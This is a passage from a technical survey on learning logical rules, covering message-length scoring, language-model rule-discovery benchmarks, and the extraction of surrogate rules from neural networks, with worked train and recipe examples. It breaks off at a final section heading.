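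Other methods handle noise without searching through separate programs. In *ANDRE*, Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026) give each possible condition three weights, for including it, negating it or leaving it out. They train the weights as in a neural network, then read off a rule. They report that ANDRE withstands moderate label noise and recovers rules much more reliably than earlier methods of this type. Its main training objective is still to predict the given labels, which doesn't distinguish between two rules that make the same predictions on all the training examples.

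### Measuring the length of the whole message

*Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) combines a penalty for broad rules with tolerance for errors. It scores each rule by the length of a message that states the rule and then uses it to encode the labelled examples. The best rule gives the shortest total message. A message of b bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−b), so the shortest message belongs to the most probable combination of rule and examples.

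One worked example uses the numbers 0 to 9. The numbers 2 and 5 are positive examples, 3 is a negative example, and the candidate rule is "the number is prime". The rule covers all three, so it misclassifies 3.

| What the message has to state | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| The condition "prime" | 2.0 |
| How reliable the rule is, for covered and uncovered numbers | 6.5 |
| That the rule covers three of the examples | 3.6 |
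| Which three of the four primes are the examples | 2.0 |
| Which of the three are positive | 3.4 |
| Total | 17.5 |

The fourth row contains the penalty for breadth. There are four ways to choose three of the four primes, so specifying the choice takes two bits. A rule that covered all ten numbers would leave 120 ways to choose three, which would take 6.9 bits. Doubling a rule's coverage adds roughly one bit for each example it covers. Muggleton's factor of 125 works the same way and corresponds to about seven bits.

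The first row favours breadth, because a condition takes fewer bits to state if its predicate appears in more of the background facts. In this example, "prime" appears in a quarter of the 16 facts that Sharma and colleagues count, so it takes 2 bits. (They list only 14 facts, which would make it 1.8 bits.) Of the twelve facts about our three trains, three use "short" and one uses "long", so "short" would take 2 bits and "long" 3.6. This difference of 1.6 bits stays the same however many examples we have, while the penalty for covering too many cases grows with every example.

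### What changed in the experiments

Sharma and colleagues tested the message-length score on 30 datasets from drug design for Alzheimer's disease, the rule-guessing game Zendo, one-dimensional visual puzzles and the trains. For each task they generated 10,000 random programs, picked the best by message length and the best by MaxSynth's cost, and compared the two on new examples. Because they applied both scores to the same programs, the comparison shows which score is better for selecting programs, regardless of how well a system searches.

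They measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on positives and accuracy on negatives. A rule that covers every example gets 50%, however rare the negatives are. The differences below are in percentage points, with standard errors.

| Condition | Advantage of message length over size plus errors |
| --- | --- |
| 30 standard tasks | no significant difference |
| 10% to 50% added noise, or noisy drug data | no significant difference |
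| 12 mixes of positives and negatives, with 20 or 50 examples | significant in 11 |
| 8 training sizes from 1 to 500 examples | significant in all 8 |
| A single training example | 6.8 ± 2.4 |

The lack of any advantage under noise may come from the settings. For noisy tasks, Sharma and colleagues set the score's prior error rate to about one in 5,000 examples, although they had relabelled up to half of the training examples at random. They suspect this prior was too optimistic.

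They also tried an approximate version of the score in a learner that searches for good combinations of rules. It beat MaxSynth by 9.2 ± 2.7 points when given only positive examples and by 25.9 ± 4.0 points when given only negative ones. These gains are partly due to MaxSynth being very weak in this setting. Its cost function favours a rule that covers everything when there are only positives, and the empty program when there are only negatives, and either would get 50%. If MaxSynth made those choices on every task, the message-length score averaged about 59% from positives only and 76% from negatives only. The 59% is a real improvement, but rules with that accuracy are still far from reliable.

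Learning from negative examples alone is possible because the message also has to specify which of the uncovered cases are the examples, and this takes fewer bits if the rule leaves fewer cases uncovered. The score therefore favours a rule that covers as much as possible without covering any of the negatives.

Sharma and colleagues then removed the preference for common predicates by assigning every predicate the same number of bits. With a single training example, the version with the preference was 6.6 ± 2.6 points more accurate. With more examples the difference was not significant, as we would expect if the penalty for breadth soon outweighs a fixed saving of a bit or two. Breadth is therefore not an error in itself, since with only one example a condition that is true of many things can be a better guess than one that is true of few.

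The method has several limits. To calculate the message length, a program must count all the cases a rule covers and those it doesn't, and so far the method has worked only where these are finite. Sampling, as in Muggleton's version of Progol, might help with very large sets. Users must also state in advance how often they expect a rule to be wrong. Neither learner guarantees the best program, since one picks from a random pool and the other approximates the score and may run out of time. MaxSynth does guarantee the best program by its own measure if it finishes its search.

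### Do shorter rules predict better?

In the largest comparison of scores so far, *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* (July 2026), Hocquette and Cropper extended Popper to find the best program under each of seven scores and ran it on more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains. They set no time limit, so each result was provably the best for its score within the permitted language. In earlier comparisons, a poor result could have come from an incomplete search.

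No score was best in every case. Minimising errors and minimising size plus errors did best overall, but size plus errors did poorly when there were few positives, because no rule was short enough for the errors it removed to outweigh its size. Choosing the smaller of two programs sometimes improved predictions and sometimes made them worse. This is a problem for the common practice of ranking programs by errors first and size second, which *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) also follows.

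All seven scores use only the number of positives missed, the number of negatives covered and, in some cases, the size of the program. On our three trains, three of the scores rank "a closed car" and "a car both short and closed" equally, and the other four rank "a closed car" higher because it is shorter. The comparison therefore does not show whether counting unlabelled cases would have helped. It also did not include the message-length score.

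Training a neural network on many other rule-learning problems doesn't remove this difficulty either. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) trains such a network and then applies it to new problems without further training. The network receives statistics about each condition, such as how often the condition holds among the positives and among the negatives. "Has a closed car" and "has a car both short and closed" agree on all three labelled trains, so their statistics would be identical.

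## Rule-discovery tests of language models

A language model can write a clause directly from a text description of the labelled trains, without a search procedure, and Prolog can check that clause like any other. Helff and colleagues built their benchmark on this idea. A generator chooses a hidden rule, creates trains and labels them with the rule, and the language model must return the shortest clause that fits. The tasks have 20 levels of difficulty, from two trains and a rule with one condition to 32 trains and a rule with five. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

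| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 100 | 90 | 72 | 46 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 99 | 93 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 93 | 29 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on such tasks | 96 | 54 | 18 | 5 |

*PBEBench* (2025) reports a separate run on open models, in which the best, gpt-oss-120b, solved 52.5% of the tasks overall.

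A clause passes if it fits the labelled trains, even if it differs from the hidden rule. At level 6 there are three westbound trains, so a clause that wrongly covers a fifth of all westbound trains has a 51% chance of covering none of those three. At level 20, with 16 westbound trains, the chance is 3%. Some clauses that pass on easier tasks may therefore be over-general.

Helff and colleagues found both over-general and over-specific rules among the failures, but they used only rule length to measure how common each was. Across all models, 7% of answers had at most two literals, and 38% of these were correct. Another 20% had eight or more, and 14% of these were correct. Overlong rules were the more common problem, but length is a poor guide to generality. A short clause is often the right answer at the lower levels, and a long one can still cover too many examples if its conditions nearly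 always hold.

### Can a model find out that its guess is wrong?

In those tasks the model can't ask for more labels, but participants in a 1960 psychology experiment by Peter Wason could. They saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them by proposing other triples and being told whether each one fit. Many guessed "even numbers increasing by two" and tried 8, 10, 12. That triple fit, but the real rule was "any increasing numbers", so no triple that matched their guess could show them that it was too narrow.

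*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turned this into a game about word meanings, using categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. If the hidden rule is "animal", the player might first see a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsius glis, all vertebrates. On each of up to 20 turns, the player either makes a final guess, or states its current hypothesis and proposes three new items. Another copy of the same model acts as the oracle and reports whether all three items fit the hidden rule.

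After the games, GPT-5-Mini compared each hypothesis with the hidden rule and chose one of five relations. These examples use the hidden rule "animal".

| Hypothesis | Relation to the hidden rule | Cases that could refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| animal | identical | none |
| mammal | included in it (too narrow) | a trout |
| living thing | includes it (too broad) | an oak |
| carnivore | partly overlapping | a cow or a Venus flytrap |
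| mineral | disjoint | any mineral or any animal |

A player makes a positive test by proposing an item it expects to fit its hypothesis, and a negative test by proposing one it expects not to fit. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that neither kind is always better. Only a negative test can refute a hypothesis that is too narrow, and only a positive test can refute one that is too broad. For instance, someone who believes that trains with a closed car are eastbound can test whether this rule over-generalises by asking about t5, whose only car is long and closed.

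Bertolazzi and colleagues drew the first three items in their games from a small part of the hidden category, to lead models to hypotheses that are too narrow. They ran 100 games with each of twelve models released between early 2025 and early 2026: GPT-5.2-Chat, GPT-5-Mini, GPT-5-Nano, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3.5-9B, MiniMax-M2.5, Llama-4-Maverick, Mistral-Small-24B, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5.

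GPT-5.2-Chat found the hidden rule in 75% of its games, GPT-OSS-120B in 68%, DeepSeek-V3.1 in 41% and GPT-5-Nano in 12%. For almost every model, the hypothesis was too narrow on more than half of the test turns. On the other turns, it was too broad, partly overlapped the hidden rule, was disjoint from it or was correct. We can't infer from these rates whether language models naturally favour narrow rules, because the choice of first items biased them towards such rules. Players that started with more widely scattered items might well have proposed rules that were too broad instead.

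Hypotheses that covered wrong cases were more of a problem in the games that models lost. In those games, nearly 40% of GPT-5.2-Chat's hypotheses partly overlapped with the hidden rule, covering some wrong cases and missing some right ones. Models also began to propose rules about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one rule about the words themselves in 23 of the 25 games it lost.

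Models differed in how they tested their hypotheses. 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 82% of Llama-4-Maverick's. About half of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests refuted its current hypothesis, compared with 18% of Llama-4-Maverick's. Models that made more negative tests won more games, as we would expect when most hypotheses are too narrow. Wrong answers from the oracle had no clear effect on who won.

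This is only a correlation, but in *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tried changing how models test their guesses. They used number triples, allowed up to 45 turns, and gave models one of two instructions that help people. The first was to propose a triple opposite to the last in some respect, and the second was to look for two rules at once, the hidden one and its complement. For the six models that reasoned at length before answering, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the instructions raised the success rate from 42% to 56% on average. For the five that answered directly, the first instruction raised it from 19% to 25% and the second lowered it to 13%. The hidden rules were generally broad, so the experiment doesn't show that the same instructions would help a model whose guess is too general.

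### Comparing cases and comparing clauses

The five relations in these games compare sets of cases, while theta-subsumption compares clauses as written. A clause covers every case covered by a clause it theta-subsumes, so the two comparisons never rank two clauses in opposite orders. But their results can differ in two ways.

One clause can cover every example that another covers even though neither theta-subsumes the other. Without background rules, for instance, theta-subsumption does not show that "animal" is more general than "mammal", or that "a closed car" is more general than "a car with a roof".

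A clause can also be strictly more general than another in form and still cover the same cases. If every train had one car, "a short car and a closed car, possibly the same one" would cover the same trains as "a car both short and closed". Adding trains with two cars would make their coverage differ again. So comparing the sets of cases that two clauses cover gives a result that depends on which cases we include, whereas a result from theta-subsumption also holds for unlisted cases.

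Comparing the sets is closer to what an auditor needs, because an extra case matters only if it can occur. But someone has to work out the sets first. In FalsifyBench, GPT-5-Mini judged them from the ordinary meanings of words, and some categories have unclear boundaries. A program can check theta-subsumption without this kind of judgement.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that reasoning before answering can make models worse at induction. They showed models short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games that followed a mixture of normal and invented rules, and asked them to state the rules. In one invented rule, a chess piece moved in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Four models answered directly (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2), and four reasoned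 first (o3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Grok-3-Mini). All eight dated from August 2024 to spring 2025.

Most models stated over 90% of the normal rules correctly. On one of the invented chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. The reasoning models also did worse on invented rules in the other three games.

This comparison has some problems. It compares different models, so the gap may have causes other than reasoning. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the true rule, and it was also one of the models tested. The records contained only legal plays, so no negative example could contradict a rule that was too broad. Several rules may also have fitted the same record.

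Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, in which each step of reasoning moves the model's belief towards or away from the truth and adds random noise. They conclude that the expected error first falls and then rises as the reasoning gets longer. This doesn't follow if all the steps have the same statistics. Each step then changes the expected squared error from E to aE + c, where a and c are fixed positive numbers, so over many steps the error can only fall or only rise.

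Jhaveri and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in the same three models. Reasoning raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B from 6% to 21%, of Qwen3-14B from 23% to 34%, and of Qwen3-32B from 33% to 41%. The models didn't make more negative tests when they reasoned, so they must have improved in some other way.

Helff and colleagues also found that reasoning models did better, though more reasoning didn't always help. At its highest reasoning setting, o4-mini improved from 13% to 21% on the hard tasks but fell from 52% to 40% on the medium ones. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the success rate fell from 96% for the shortest tenth of its answers to 0% for the longest tenth. Harder tasks lead to longer answers, so length may not be what causes the errors. Overall, the evidence suggests that reasoning helps with induction, though the game records may be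 an exception.

### Results from the second half of 2026

Newer models find hidden rules more often, but discovery still limits their performance. In *DiG-bench* (August 2026), a model has to work out a game's rules to win it. Claude Opus 5 did best, winning 50 of the 70 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, but it won 69 when the researchers told it the rules, so most of its difficulty lay in finding them.

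*Unsatz* (November 2026) tests scientific discovery in 80 artificial worlds. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of them, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and no other model solved more than 24. These worlds differ too much from the train tasks for us to compare the scores, but the results show that the strongest models of late 2026 still fail on many problems of this general kind. The scores on FalsifyBench and the train tasks come from older models, so they probably understate what current models can do.

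A model that states a rule correctly may not act on it. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) measured the correlation between how well players of text games stated the hidden rules and how efficiently they played. It was 0.85 for people and 0.54 for language models. An auditor who asks a model which rule it follows could therefore get an answer that doesn't match its behaviour.

### Checking a language model's proposals with Prolog

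A language model can propose rules for a logic program to check. *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) keeps Popper's loop but replaces the constraint solver with a language model. In each round, the model proposes three programs and Prolog runs them on the examples. If none is complete and consistent, the model receives feedback on whether the best program was too general or too specific, along with some of the examples that program got wrong. ALBI keeps any clause that covers at least one positive example and no negative ones, then works on the remaining positives.

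ALBI solved all 30 tasks in a standard set with each of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Popper also solved all 30. ALBI needed 1.4 to 1.7 rounds on average, compared with 6.8 for Popper, but took 4 to 20 times as long. It also solved all 30 when the predicates had meaningless names, so it didn't depend on clues in the original names.

If Prolog finishes every check, the final program covers every listed positive example and no listed negative one, whatever proposed it. Unlike Popper, ALBI doesn't guarantee a smallest correct program, and a failed ALBI run doesn't prove that no correct program exists. GPT 5.4 Pro used a way of writing lists that the task's language bias didn't include, so we can't count the candidate rules in advance. The formula for random examples requires that count.

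The check depends on negative examples, and one task, about which variables in a computer program can point to which others, had none. Gemini wrote the textbook rules. GPT 5.4 Pro also found a correct rule but introduced an error while trying to shorten it, and the incorrect version still passed. According to Benterki and colleagues, Popper's solution relied on coincidences in the facts and would fail on larger programs. All three solutions count as successes in the 100% score.

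In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to invent predicates. Prolog runs these on sample cases, and Aleph then uses them to learn rules. They disguised poker hands as trains, with each card as a car. Aleph alone learned none of the nine kinds of hand when it could pick out cards in any order. With predicates from seven language models, it succeeded in 58% of trials on average. This rose to 80% when the models could revise their predicates after seeing Prolog's results, and to 73% when they instead criticised their own predicates.

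Such a check can miss over-generalisation, as it does with one rule that they present as a success. The rule classifies a hand as "one pair" if two of its cards have the same rank, which is also true of two pairs, three of a kind, a full house and four of a kind. These hands make up about one in seven of those the rule covers in a standard deck. No example could contradict the rule, because all the negative examples for each kind of hand came from lower-ranked kinds.

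Errors can also enter before the check. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (Yang, Wu and Yue, 2025) uses language models to choose the predicates and translate written descriptions into facts, and MaxSynth to learn the rules. With 10% of the training labels flipped, the system was about 88% accurate at judging which shoes suit business and 77% to 81% accurate on the game Zendo, depending on the language model. An earlier method, in which the language model writes the rule as code, reached at least 95% on shoes but no more than 60% on Zendo.

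MaxSynth treats the translated facts as true, so it can't detect a mistranslation. It also doesn't penalise broad rules. Yang and colleagues give an example of an output rule that accepts any expensive formal shoe, which covers 60 of the 720 possible shoes. The true rule also requires black leather and covers three.

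## Experiments that fit rules to a neural network's answers

A trained neural network can supply the labels that a rule learner needs, and nobody has to look inside it. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Choose some inputs, for example at random.
2. Run the network on them and record its answers as labels.
3. Learn rules from those labels.
4. Run the network and the rules on fresh inputs and count how often they agree.

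The rules are then a surrogate for the network, which is a readable model fitted to the network's outputs to describe it. The share of agreement in step 4 is the surrogate's fidelity. A global surrogate has to match the network on every kind of input that matters for its task, while a local surrogate explains a single answer and has to match the network only near the chosen input. Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks since the late 1980s, according to *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026).

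A surrogate rule's fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with the network, depends on the inputs. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines fidelity both for a fixed list of inputs and as the probability of agreement on an input drawn from a given distribution. Suppose a network classifies a train as eastbound exactly when it has a car that is both short and closed, while the surrogate rule requires only a closed car. They disagree on four of the fourteen make-ups, so fidelity is 71% if all make-ups are equally common. If only 1% of trains have one of those four make-ups, fidelity is 99%.

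Fidelity also combines two kinds of error. The surrogate in this example covers nine make-ups and the network accepts five of them, so its precision against the network is 5/9, or 56%. Its recall is 100% because it covers everything the network accepts. Low precision indicates an over-general surrogate, and a single fidelity figure can hide it.

### Asking the network for counterexamples

In the example above, an auditor who can query the network would try t5, whose only car is long and closed. The network's answer, "not eastbound", rules out "a closed car" and every more general clause. If the rule and the network disagree on 1% of traffic, 105 random queries have a 35% chance of finding no disagreement.

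Mislabelled examples are not a concern if the network always gives the same answer to the same input, because a surrogate should reproduce the network's answers, even the wrong ones. Each input should still be possible, unlike a train whose only car is both short and long.

Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) built a rule learner around such queries in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*. They adapted a 1992 algorithm by Angluin and others for Horn rules about yes-or-no attributes. The algorithm starts with no rules, so it initially allows every combination of attributes. It adds or tightens a rule when the network rejects a combination that the current rules allow, and weakens any rules that forbid a combination the network accepts.

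*Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* (2018) describes the weakening step, which keeps only conclusions that are true of the counterexample. Suppose the current rule is "a nurse is a woman and lives in Europe", and the network accepts a description of a female nurse in Asia. The rule then becomes "a nurse is a woman". For a target with m rules and n attributes, the original algorithm needs at most on the order of m × n equivalence queries and m² × n membership queries.

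Blum and colleagues had to adapt this algorithm to use it on a network. A network can classify an input, but it can't answer an equivalence query, which requires evaluating a whole set of rules. They therefore use Angluin's substitute, which tests the rules on a random batch of inputs and treats any disagreement with the network as a counterexample. Language models also take sentences as input, so a program has to turn each combination of attributes into a sentence and translate the model's answer back.

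The third problem is that a network's answers may not match any set of Horn rules. The adapted algorithm therefore looks for the Horn envelope, the strongest set of Horn rules that hold for the network. Each rule is true of the network, but together they may allow descriptions that the network rejects. For example, suppose a network accepts descriptions that mention either a man or a woman, and rejects those that mention both or neither. "Not both" is a Horn rule, but "at least one of the two" is not, because it has two alternative conclusions. The envelope therefore also allows descriptions that mention neither. More queries would not help, because no stricter set of Horn rules is true of the network.

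The adapted algorithm always stops, but it can take exponential time if the network's behaviour is far from any set of Horn rules. Blum and colleagues proved that learning the envelope in polynomial time is as hard as learning arbitrary propositional formulas.

### What a sample of answers can establish

If a surrogate agrees with the network on all of 105 random inputs, we can be 95% confident only that they disagree on less than about 3% of inputs. Like the earlier guarantees for random examples, this bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way.

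The formula behind those guarantees also assumes that the rule fits every example, which surrogates rarely do. Ozaki and colleagues extended it to rules that misclassify up to k training examples, but their version can give too small a sample size. For a million candidate rules, one allowed mistake, an error limit of 1% and 95% confidence, it gives 1,852 examples. If every candidate has an error rate just over 1% and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 15%, instead of the intended 5%. Testing the finished surrogate on a separate sample is simpler, because the number of rules the learner considered no longer matters.

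### Rules that rank recipes

In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) applied the full procedure to people's food preferences. They took 100 popular recipes from an Italian cookery site and surveyed 54 people. Each person ranked 21 recipes, ten at a time in three overlapping lists, which gave 210 pairs per person. Each pair's label was "first preferred", "second preferred" or, where the lists did not settle the order, "uncertain" (about 17% of pairs).

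Fossemò and colleagues then trained a separate network for each person on 157 pairs and tested it on the other 53. On average, the networks predicted the correct label out of three 82.72% of the time. The surrogate experiments used only the ten people whose networks were most accurate, so the results may not carry over to less accurate networks.

Their rule learner was ILASP, an ILP system that learns answer set programs, a form of logic programming related to Prolog. ILASP can learn weak constraints, which give each recipe a cost instead of classifying it. Here is one of their learned theories, slightly simplified and with the most important constraint first:

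```
:~ value(dairies,V), category(3).   [ V@5]
:~ value(stewing,V).                [ V@4]
:~ value(difficulty,V).             [-V@3]
:~ value(meat,V).                   [-V@2]
:~ value(vegetables,V).             [-V@1]
```

The number after "@" is a priority level, and the expression before it is a penalty. To compare two recipes, we start at level 5 and prefer the one with the lower penalty, moving down a level only if they tie. Category 3 is first courses, such as pasta, so at level 5 a first course's penalty rises with the amount of dairy it contains, and all other dishes have a penalty of zero. At lower levels, stewing raises a recipe's penalty, while difficulty, meat and vegetables reduce it.

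This is easy to read, but the first line ranks a pasta dish with a little cheese below every dish that is not a first course, whatever else the two contain. Someone who reads the line as "this person dislikes creamy pasta" could easily miss how broadly it applies.

Theta-subsumption does not directly order theories made of weak constraints. Adding a condition to an ordinary clause can only reduce what it covers, whereas adding a weak constraint can reverse the order of some pairs, break ties between others and leave the rest unchanged. So if a theory ranks one pair wrongly, we can't discard a whole family of longer or shorter theories, the way Popper does with ordinary programs.

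### How well the rules matched the networks

For the global surrogates, ILASP learned rules from 45, 105 or 190 pairs that the network had labelled, and the rules were tested on a further 105 pairs. ILASP is slow when there are many features, so Fossemò and colleagues also tried two shortcuts based on principal component analysis, a method that finds combinations of features that vary together. One shortcut keeps only the features with the largest weights in the leading combinations. The other gives ILASP the combinations themselves. The table shows average fidelity and learning time, with eight combinations for the first shortcut and ten for the second.

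| Pairs for learning | All features | Selected features | Combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 67%, 1.2 minutes | 68%, 1.1 minutes | 70%, 5 seconds |
| 105 | 72%, 1.7 hours | 74%, 16 minutes | 72%, 13 seconds |
| 190 | 65%, 6.2 hours | 66%, 1.9 hours | 69%, 25 seconds |

Fidelity was about 70% throughout, so the rules disagreed with the network on roughly three pairs in ten. With 105 test pairs, the margin of error for one person is about nine percentage points either way. The average over ten people is more precise, but differences of a point or two between columns are probably too small to rank the methods. Fossemò and colleagues describe the pairs as random, but 45, 105 and 190 are exactly the numbers of pairs that 10, 15 and 20 recipes can form. If each sample came from so few recipes, its pairs are not independent and the margin may be wider.

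A larger test would have taken very little time. One hundred recipes form only 4,950 pairs, and a network can label all of them almost instantly. The slow step was learning the rules. Checking a finished theory against every pair would have removed the sampling error for these recipes.

Precision and recall were much lower than fidelity. The best fidelity in the table was 74%, with a precision of 42% and a recall of 47%. Fossemò and colleagues link such low scores to the small number of uncertain pairs. A theory predicts "uncertain" only if two recipes tie at every level, which probably happens less often than the network answers "uncertain".

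Surprisingly, 105 pairs gave better results than 190. Fossemò and colleagues compared both samples with the networks' training data and found that the smaller sample was more similar, which they call a coincidence. They suggest that the networks make more errors on unfamiliar pairs, which would give ILASP inconsistent labels. This explanation is plausible, but they could have tested it by drawing several samples of each size. Such errors are also a problem for auditors, because a network's odd answers to unfamiliar inputs are part of its behaviour, and a short set of rules may fit them badly.

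Part of the gap comes from the vocabulary. The networks' inputs had 36 classes of ingredient, but the rules could use only 12 broader ones, because ILASP would otherwise have taken too long. "Meat", for instance, combines beef, chicken, pork, rabbit, sheep and turkey. If a network ranks pork dishes high and rabbit dishes low, no rule about meat can reproduce that, however many pairs ILASP learns from. The rules also had at most five constraints. In a preliminary test, raising that limit from one to five had increased fidelity by 11 to 13 points. The experiments do not separate the effects of vocabulary, length and choice of pairs.

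The fastest method also produces rules that are hard to read, because they refer to weighted mixtures of dozens of features. Fossemò and colleagues therefore translate each mixture back into the few features with the largest weights. The fidelity figures appear to be for the original rules, so the translated versions that people read may match the network less well.

They also ran ILASP directly on the people's answers, without a network. With selected features, the learned rules predicted 77.5% of held-out answers, though learning took about 43 hours. The test pairs were different, so the comparison is rough, but the networks' answers were apparently no easier to summarise as rules than the people's.

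### Is a gap unavoidable?

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* calls the fidelity gap "irreducible" for rules extracted after training, and proposes networks whose structure is itself a logical formula. "Irreducible" is too strong as a general claim. For the fourteen train make-ups, rules listing every combination a network accepts would match it perfectly. The gap comes from wanting rules that are short and use familiar words.

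Some surrogates match the network's answers much more closely than the recipe rules do. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) extracts rules from a simple kind of neural network that classifies the points of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. The table compares its method with an earlier one, LogicXGNN.

| Dataset | New method | LogicXGNN |
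| --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 90.7% fidelity, 77 rules | 78.6% fidelity, 318 rules |
| Citeseer | 83.5% fidelity, 72 rules | 76.6% fidelity, 445 rules |
| PubMed | 99.9% fidelity, 31 rules | 69.7% fidelity, 153 rules |

The method with fewer rules had higher fidelity on all three datasets, so choosing better conditions can matter more than adding rules. But 77 rules are still a lot for a person to keep in mind.

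### Explaining one answer at a time

For the local surrogates, Fossemò and colleagues picked 100 pairs of recipes per person. They made many slightly altered copies of each pair by adding random noise to the features, had the network label the copies, and learned a separate theory for each original pair. The test was whether that theory gave the network's answer for the original pair. These are the results with 105 copies and selected features:

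| Size of the noise | Fidelity | Time per pair | Constraints per theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 66% | 16 minutes | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 86% | 3 minutes | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 97% | 4 seconds | 1.1 |
| 0.001 | 98% | 4 seconds | 1.0 |

The high figures at the bottom are less impressive than they look, because with very little noise more than 90% of the copies can have the same label, and always guessing the most common label might do about as well. The test also used only the pair at the centre, so it doesn't measure how far from that pair the rule still holds. A reader needs to know this before applying the rule to other pairs, because a rule such as "the dish with less browning wins" may be right for two particular recipes but wrong for most others.

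Between 5% and 10% of the pairs produced a theory with no constraints, usually because the network had answered "uncertain" for nearly every copy. Fossemò and colleagues left these cases out because they weren't sure how to test an empty theory. But by their definition, an empty theory gives both recipes the same cost and so predicts "uncertain", which may often have been correct. Leaving these cases out could have lowered the reported fidelity.

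Learning many local theories is also slow. With 190 copies and noise of 0.1, each theory took about 400 seconds, so explaining 105 pairs would take almost 12 hours. A single global theory, learned from 190 pairs with the same selected features, took less than two hours.

An earlier experiment shows that a local surrogate can be too general even when the program chooses its own queries. In *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019) combined Aleph with LIME, which finds the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier by blanking out different parts and recording how the classifier's output changes. They then swapped pairs of important parts, had the network classify each new image, and gave the results to Aleph as positive and negative examples.

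The experiments used a small network that classified images of coloured squares. In the first task, an image was positive if a green square was to the left of a blue one. For one such image, the swaps produced three positive and four negative examples, and Aleph found exactly the right rule.

The second task was to recognise towers, which have a blue square at the bottom and a green and a cyan square above it in either order. From five positive and six negative examples, Aleph learned that a cyan square must be on top of another square. This rule classified nine of the eleven examples correctly. It covers four of the six ways to stack the three colours, but two of those four have green at the bottom and so are not towers. When the program also included a patch of background, Aleph learned instead that cyan must be above blue. If "above" allows a square in between, that rule still covers one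 wrong stack. Rabold and colleagues call the tower rules "too general". An obvious next step would be to have the network classify a stack with green at the bottom that the rule covers, then rerun Aleph with the new label.

### Scores that do not measure fidelity

Shakerin and Gupta (2020), in *White-box Induction From SVM Models*, extracted rules from support vector machines, which are classifiers whose decisions depend on a small number of training examples called support vectors. Their program, SHAP-FOIL, picks the support vector most similar to the largest number of examples. It then adds conditions to a clause in order of how much each feature contributed to the classifier's decision on that support vector. If the clause is accurate enough, the program keeps it, sets aside the examples it covers and continues with the rest.

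On a heart disease dataset, this method produced six rules. One predicts heart disease in a man who has a particular type of chest pain and at least one affected major vessel. The rules were 90% accurate, compared with 78% for Aleph and 80% for the support vector machine itself.

Shakerin and Gupta describe this as high fidelity, but they measured how well the rules predicted the true diagnoses, not how often they agreed with the classifier. If both scores come from the same patients, a rule set with 90% accuracy must disagree with a classifier that has 80% accuracy on at least 10% of them. The two accuracies only limit what the fidelity could be:

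| Dataset | Classifier's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Possible fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autism | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| Kidney disease | 99% | 97% | 96% to 98% |
| Credit | 84% | 83% | 67% to 99% |
| Heart disease | 80% | 90% | 70% to 90% |

The credit rules have nearly the same accuracy as the classifier but might give a different answer for a third of the applicants. The heart disease rules predict the disease better than the classifier does, which makes them useful to a doctor but an imperfect description of the classifier. Shakerin and Gupta also note that SHAP-FOIL usually stops adding conditions too early where training data are sparse. They suggest generating new examples there and having the classifier label them. Such queries could expose an over-general rule.

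A different score can miss over-general rules completely. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) used ILASP to describe agents that had learned by trial and error to carry shelves in a simulated warehouse. Under one learned rule, an agent turns right if it is carrying a requested shelf and the delivery point is at least one cell to the east.

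The main measure, the activation rate, is the percentage of the agents' actions that the rules also allowed. A rule that always allowed an agent to go forward would score 100% for that action, because the measure ignores the times the agent did something else. The learning step did penalise such rules, since every example listed the actions the agent had not taken, but the published score does not. Although the measure favours broad rules, the overall rate was still just under 30% at the end of training, up from about 8% early on. It was generally lower in larger warehouses.

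### Same answers, different reasons

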